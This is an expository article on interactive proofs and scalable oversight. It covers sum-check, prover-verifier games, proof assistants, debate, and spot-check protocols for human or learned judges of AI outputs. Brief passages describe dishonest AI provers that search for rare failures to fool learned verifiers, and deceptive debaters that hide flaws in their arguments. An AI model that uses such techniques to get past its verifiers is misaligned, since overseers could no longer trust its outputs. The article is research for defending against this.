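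Training data would be no obstacle, since ordinary software can produce any number of accepted sum-check transcripts. The length of the proofs is a bigger problem. Amit and colleagues prove that transcript learning reaches a verifiability of 1 − ε on average if the number of training examples is at least

4C²B²L²/ε²

where C is the largest number of tokens the prover sends, B limits the size of the parameters, and L limits how fast the network's scores change with them. The proof also assumes that the chance of reproducing an accepted transcript is a concave function of the parameters, meaning that it has no false peaks on which training could get stuck. Real networks generally violate this assumption, so the formula is only a rough guide. A sum-check proof with 20 variables and degree 3 has 80 field elements, compared with two coefficients for a greatest common divisor. If that means 40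 times as many tokens, the formula asks for 1,600 times as many examples, with everything else equal.

Training with verifier feedback would be hard to start, because a network that gets only about 80% of field elements right would almost never write a proof that the verifier accepts, and so would have almost no accepted proofs to learn from.

Language models that can run code have been tested as provers in multi-round protocols. In *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*, Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 100 tasks with exact verifiers. In one task, the model has to show that two graphs (sets of points joined by lines) have different structures. The verifier secretly picks one of the graphs and relabels its points at random, and the model has to identify which graph it was. If the structures were the same, the model could only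 guess, so a long run of right answers is convincing evidence that they differ.

Of the 40 multi-round tasks, which include sum-check, GPT-5.6 Sol solved an average of 21 and GPT-5.6 Terra 9.3. Shu and colleagues deliberately made these tasks hard, and newer models may do better. The models could use software for the arithmetic, so their failures are poor evidence of how well they can do it themselves. In 17.5% of Sol's runs and 45% of Terra's, the model made mistakes with the protocol or in managing its tools and time.

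### When the verifier is learned too

Many tasks have no exact check that a programmer could write down. For these tasks, *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) trains the verifier as well as the prover. Training rewards the verifier for giving the right answer and the prover for getting a "yes", even when "yes" is wrong. In one example, the verifier decides whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the most convincing spot, and the verifier learned to check whether a blue plus sign was there.

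The outcome depends on whether the verifier or the prover commits to a strategy first. Anil and colleagues prove that if the verifier commits before seeing the problem, and the prover then responds as well as possible, the stable outcomes of the game are exactly the complete and sound protocols. If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send messages that carry no information. If both commit at once, they can get stuck in a state where the verifier ignores the prover and neither can gain by changing only its own strategy.

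Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, show that this result fails without restrictive assumptions about the two players. They restore the connection by scoring the players on their worst input instead of their average performance. However, ordinary training minimizes average loss on a finite set of examples, and their experiments don't use the more advanced methods that would bring training closer to the theorem.

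In one of these experiments, GPT-4o acted as the prover, and the weaker GPT-4o mini acted as the verifier and had to decide whether a Python program met its specification. Half the programs contained a planted bug, typically a change of about seven characters. The best protocols improved the verifier's accuracy by around 11% compared with training the verifier alone. The researchers also asked the verifier about each test program ten times and counted the programs it misjudged every time. Most protocols reduced this number but didn't eliminate it. Hammond and Adam-Day write that their approach should not yet "be understood as guaranteeing safety".

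Learning the verifier gives up worst-case soundness. The theorems describe ideal players, and a dishonest prover can search for rare failures that random tests miss. Anil and colleagues tested for such failures by freezing the verifier and optimizing messages to fool it. Verifiers trained with a cooperative prover were easy to deceive. Theirs held up well, though a better attack might still fool them.

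Part of the guarantee still holds if one can bound how often each check gives the wrong result. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies a person who questions a language model about a claim. The person accepts the claim after enough successful checks and rejects it as soon as one fails. Both the person and the model may make mistakes. If a false claim passes each check with probability at most one half, whatever the model has said before, it passes 20 checks less than once in a million times. But a true claim that passes each check with probability 99% passes all 20 only 82% of the time, so extra checks improve soundness but reduce completeness.

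The bound on each check has to come from outside the theory. If a conference schedule violates one of its 100 requirements, a person who picks one requirement at random and checks it correctly has a 1% chance of finding the conflict. No comparable bound is available for a language model acting as the verifier, so *Trust but Verify* (2026) makes no formal claim about its language-model verifiers and tests only whether the answers they accept are more accurate in practice. Zhang and colleagues found that this was true for some pairs of models but not for others.

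### Proof assistants

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language such as Lean. It tests every step against fixed logical rules, so the writer of the proof doesn't have to be reliable. A language model can try many proofs, most of them wrong, and the proof assistant will accept only valid ones.

The checker's error messages also help models improve failed attempts. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026) tests whether models can prove statements about pairs of programs. Over 1,000 attempts, the share of correct proofs rose from 56.4% on the first response to 79.7% after the models used this feedback to revise their work. Opus improved from 54.5% to 97.5%. The checks also caught false claims that the models had judged true.

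A network that replaces the proof checker can accept bad proofs, as other learned verifiers can. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) trains models to predict Lean's verdict. To reduce the number of bad proofs accepted, it requires agreement between two models or among four out of five predictions from one model. Such predictions can help sort candidates or provide a training signal, but only Lean can determine whether a proof is valid.

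With an exact checker, this approach works even for very long proofs. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic (November 2026) describes how dozens of AI agents under one researcher took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic published the proof in September 2026.

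People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model can translate an informal claim into a different theorem and then prove that theorem correctly. For finite-field arithmetic, the statement is easy to check because the definition of a remainder fits on one line. A model could write a multiplication routine for a 255-bit field, along with a proof that the routine returns the right remainder for every pair of inputs, and the proof assistant would need to check the proof only once.

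## Can a human or learned judge be questioned at finite-field points?

A proof assistant can only check statements written in a formal language, but many questions about the output of AI systems, such as whether a contract clause is fair, depend on somebody's judgment. Interactive proofs let a weak verifier check enormous computations, but the verifier has to evaluate polynomials at random elements of a finite field. If part of the computation is a lawyer's opinion, the verifier may need the value of that opinion at one of these random points, which no lawyer can give.

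### Turning logic into polynomials

Arithmetization rewrites a logical formula as a polynomial, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

- NOT x becomes 1 − x
- x AND y becomes xy
- x OR y becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y)

The statement "exactly one of x and y is true" is (x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y), which becomes

P(x, y) = (1 − (1 − x)(1 − y))(1 − xy)

P agrees with the formula at the four 0/1 inputs, equalling 1 at (0, 1) and (1, 0) and 0 at the other two. P also has values at all other points. For example, P(2, 3) = (−1)(−5) = 5 modulo 7. This number has no logical meaning, but the sum-check protocol relies on such values to detect false claims. The four 0/1 values add up to 2, the number of ways to make the formula true, and a sum-check can prove this total with one evaluation of P at a random point.

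The same rules also cover "for every" and "there is". Take the claim that for every x there is a y that makes the formula true. "There is a y" means that y = 0 works OR y = 1 works. Since P(x, 0) = x and P(x, 1) = 1 − x, this part becomes

E(x) = 1 − (1 − x)x = 1 − x + x²

"For every x" is an AND, so the whole claim evaluates to E(0) × E(1) = 1 × 1 = 1, which means it is true.

Each such step can double the degree, so 20 of them could raise a degree of 2 to about two million. The protocol prevents this by replacing x² with x, which has the same value at 0 and 1. Here it turns E(x) into the constant 1. Extra rounds check that the prover made the replacement honestly.

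Formulas of this kind can express every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, meaning an amount bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. PSPACE includes deciding who wins many board games with perfect play. IP is the class of problems for which a single untrusted prover can convince a verifier that runs in polynomial time. The two classes are the same by Adi Shamir's 1992 theorem, IP = PSPACE.

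### Why a human judge breaks the proof

Suppose a contract has two sections with two clauses each, both numbered from 0, and J(x, y) is 1 if a lawyer finds clause y of section x fair. An AI system claims that every section contains a fair clause. Arithmetization works as before until the verifier needs J(2, 3), which the lawyer can't judge because the contract has no section 2 or clause 3.

The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) bases a general argument on this problem. People can answer questions, but nobody can write a person down as a circuit of logic gates and convert the gates to polynomials. Complexity theorists call such a black box an oracle, and they say a result relativizes if it still holds when the prover and the verifier can both consult the same oracle, for any choice of oracle. IP = PSPACE doesn't relativize. *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang,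 Chor and colleagues, 1992) proved that IP and PSPACE differ for almost every random oracle, a function whose answers are independent coin flips.

Strictly speaking, the missing value does exist. Exactly one polynomial has degree at most 1 in each variable and agrees with the lawyer at all four clauses. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, give the general formula, which for two variables is

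(1 − x)(1 − y) · J(0, 0) + (1 − x)y · J(0, 1) + x(1 − y) · J(1, 0) + xy · J(1, 1)

If the lawyer finds every clause fair except (0, 1), the value at (2, 3) modulo 7 is 2 + 0 + 3 + 6 = 11 ≡ 4. If the lawyer approved that clause too, the value would be 1. The value depends on every answer, so with a million clauses the verifier would need a million opinions to compute it. The prover could supply the value and prove it with another sum-check, but that proof ends at a new random point, where the verifier has the same problem.

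For example, at the point where every coordinate equals one half, all the weights are equal, so in a large enough field the value determines how many clauses the lawyer would approve. Answering a question at this point therefore requires reading the contract, however long it is.

The team therefore proposes, as a heuristic, that a result about interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. They don't claim that relativizing is sufficient, and they would welcome a method that breaks the rule. They also make an exception for stronger verifiers, such as the exact programs that Amit and colleagues used to check greatest common divisors. Field arithmetic falls under this exception because a short program fully defines the right answer.

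### Two provers instead of one

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, avoids field points by adding a second prover that argues the opposite side. In the contract example, the skeptic picks a section, the advocate picks a clause in it, and the lawyer reads that one clause. The advocate can always win if every section contains a fair clause; otherwise, the skeptic can win by picking a section without one. The players choose only zeros and ones, so the lawyer gets only ordinary questions. With perfect play, debate can decide every problem in PSPACE, and this holds relative to any oracle.

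Debate relies on a strong assumption about the provers. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that the two AI systems must be equally able and properly motivated to debate, and that one of them must be truthful. A dishonest debater may also build an argument whose flaw is too hard for the opponent to find. UK AISI's research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory* calls debate one of the most promising candidates for supervising very capable systems, but says that all existing versions fall short in some way.

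### One prover and a few spot checks

A single prover can't replace debate for every computation. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that for some computations with a random oracle, the verifier must ask roughly as many questions as the computation has steps. This holds even if the prover and verifier exchange many messages and the dishonest prover has limited computing power.

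The proof works by changing a single answer. Suppose the result is the parity of a million yes-or-no answers, and a dishonest prover flips one answer in its records but otherwise behaves honestly. A verifier that asks the oracle 1,000 of the million questions misses the change 99.9% of the time. It then sees exactly what it would see if the flipped answer were true, so it has to accept.

Chen and colleagues avoid this by restricting the computation. They call it ε-robust if the result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. Parity isn't robust at all, and neither is any other modular sum. But if 70% of a million answers are yes, the majority survives almost 20% wrong answers. In their simplest protocol for robust computations:

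1. The prover runs the whole computation, records every question and answer, and commits to the list with a Merkle tree.
2. It proves that the computation, given these answers, leads to the claimed result. This part contains no judgment, so ordinary proof methods work.
3. The verifier picks about 2/ε entries at random, and the prover reveals them.
4. The verifier puts those questions to the oracle and rejects if any answer differs.

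The result can be false only if more than a fraction ε of the answers are wrong. For ε = 20%, the chance of getting no wrong answers to ten random questions is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. With 125 questions, it is below 2⁻⁴⁰. The number of questions needed doesn't depend on the length of the computation.

Chen and colleagues also give versions that work against provers with unlimited computing power, though the verifier then has to do more work on long computations. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the numbers of oracle questions for a soundness error of 2^(−σ) are:

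| Assumption about the computation or oracle | Verifier's questions | Dishonest provers covered |
|---|---|---|
| Robust, with all questions fixed in advance | σ/ε | All |
| Robust, with d levels of follow-up questions | σd/ε | All |
| Robust, with any follow-up questions | σ/ε | Those that can't break the hash function |
| Oracle is a low-degree polynomial | 1 | Those that can't solve a certain lattice problem |

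They argue that robustness is natural for human judgment. People make mistakes, so a result that depends on every answer wouldn't mean much, and one can ask several people and take the majority. But this only helps against scattered mistakes, and UK AISI warns that human biases are highly correlated across judges and over time. If the judge is consistently wrong, an honest proof will confirm the wrong conclusion, because the protocol only shows what follows from the judge's answers.

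The theorems assume that the prover can consult the oracle for every answer in the computation, but in practice no lawyer will answer a million questions, so an AI prover would have to predict most of the answers. If it predicts each one with 99% accuracy, it passes all of ten checks 90% of the time but all of 125 checks only 28% of the time, so the verifier would have to tolerate a few mismatches.

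Signatures remove the need for robustness. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026), the judge digitally signs each answer. Checking a signature is an ordinary calculation, so the prover can prove that every answer it used has a valid signature, and the verifier doesn't have to question the judge. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2026) extends this to long-running computations, with a short proof that the prover updates after each step. Signatures work even if a single answer decides the result, but the prover can't predict them, so the judge has to actually answer every question.

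### When the oracle is a polynomial

The method in the last row of the table uses only one question, but at a random field point. The prover commits to a polynomial G that passes through all the questions and a polynomial F that passes through all the answers. The verifier picks a random field element u, gets G(u) and F(u) from the prover, and checks that the oracle's answer to G(u) is F(u). With about a million questions, an oracle of degree 20 and a field of 2¹²⁴ elements, a false F passes this check with probability about 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

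The impossibility proof doesn't apply here because nobody can change just one answer of a low-degree polynomial. Changing one changes almost all the others.

Chen and colleagues assume that both sides can query the oracle at any field point. This is reasonable for a database if the verifier trusts whoever runs the software, since the software can compute the weighted sum over all the entries. For a human judge, it amounts to assuming that the problem UK AISI's team raised is already solved.

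### Learned judges

A neural network can replace the lawyer, and whether arithmetization then works depends on what the verifier knows about the network. If the weights are public and the network uses only integers, it is a large logic circuit that one can arithmetize gate by gate. To keep the degree low, proof systems usually treat each gate's output as a separate value, so an AND gate with inputs a and b and output c gives the equation c − ab = 0. Chiesa and colleagues note that researchers have built proofs of inference for networks ranging from convolutional ones, common in image recognition, to large language models. The judge is then no longer an oracle, and the proof needs neither robustness nor a second prover. As with any proof of inference, the verdict may still be wrong.

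If the weights are hidden, one can still try to feed the network numbers other than 0 and 1, which is impossible with a lawyer. But its answers at 0 and 1 don't determine what it does elsewhere. These three formulas all compute x AND y correctly on bits, and ReLU networks can compute the last two:

| Formula | Value at (2, 3) |
|---|---|
| xy | 6 |
| ReLU(x + y − 1) | 4 |
| x − ReLU(x − y) | 2 |

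Only the first is the polynomial that the verifier needs. The second also gives different results for inputs that are equal in the field. For example, 3 and −4 are equal modulo 7, but ReLU(2 + 3 − 1) is 4 and ReLU(2 − 4 − 1) is 0. In a 31-bit field, a random coordinate is typically around a billion, far from any input the network was trained on.

Training the network on field points as well would be hard. For 20-bit questions, each training target is a weighted sum of about a million of the judge's answers, which the network would have to match exactly. A better option is to build the judge as a polynomial from the start. The networks of Ghodsi and colleagues square their hidden values instead of applying a ReLU, so with integer weights and five such layers, the output is a polynomial of degree at most 32. If the owner ran such a network modulo p, it would have a well-defined value at every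 field point, even with hidden weights. However, that value is a score, and turning it into a yes or no takes a comparison, which isn't a low-degree polynomial.

An ordinary black-box network is therefore in the same position as the lawyer, and spot checks work for both. Guan and colleagues tested this with a small network that guesses a handwritten digit from six visible pixels and is right on 59.4% of random views. Each oracle question was whether the network reads a given view as, say, a 5, and the computation took the majority over many views of the same image. For a soundness error of 2⁻⁴⁰, the verifier's median number of questions stayed between 74 and 80 as the number of views rose from 256 to 67 million. With 67 million views, the verifier needed 12% of the time of a direct calculation, and the prover about 60 times as much.

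Their protocol needs no cryptography. When the prover is an AI model running on the verifier's own machine, the verifier can save its state, ask for one entry of the list, restore the saved state and ask for another. Restoring the state erases the earlier question, so the prover can't adapt its next answer to it and doesn't have to commit to the list with hashes.

Guan and colleagues chose 50 images for which the majority was robust, so the experiment doesn't show how common robustness is. They point out that a verifier could estimate a plain majority just as well without a prover, by sampling about as many views itself. The protocol becomes useful when the computation does more with the answers than take a majority, such as using them to choose later questions, and they have not yet tested it on such a task.
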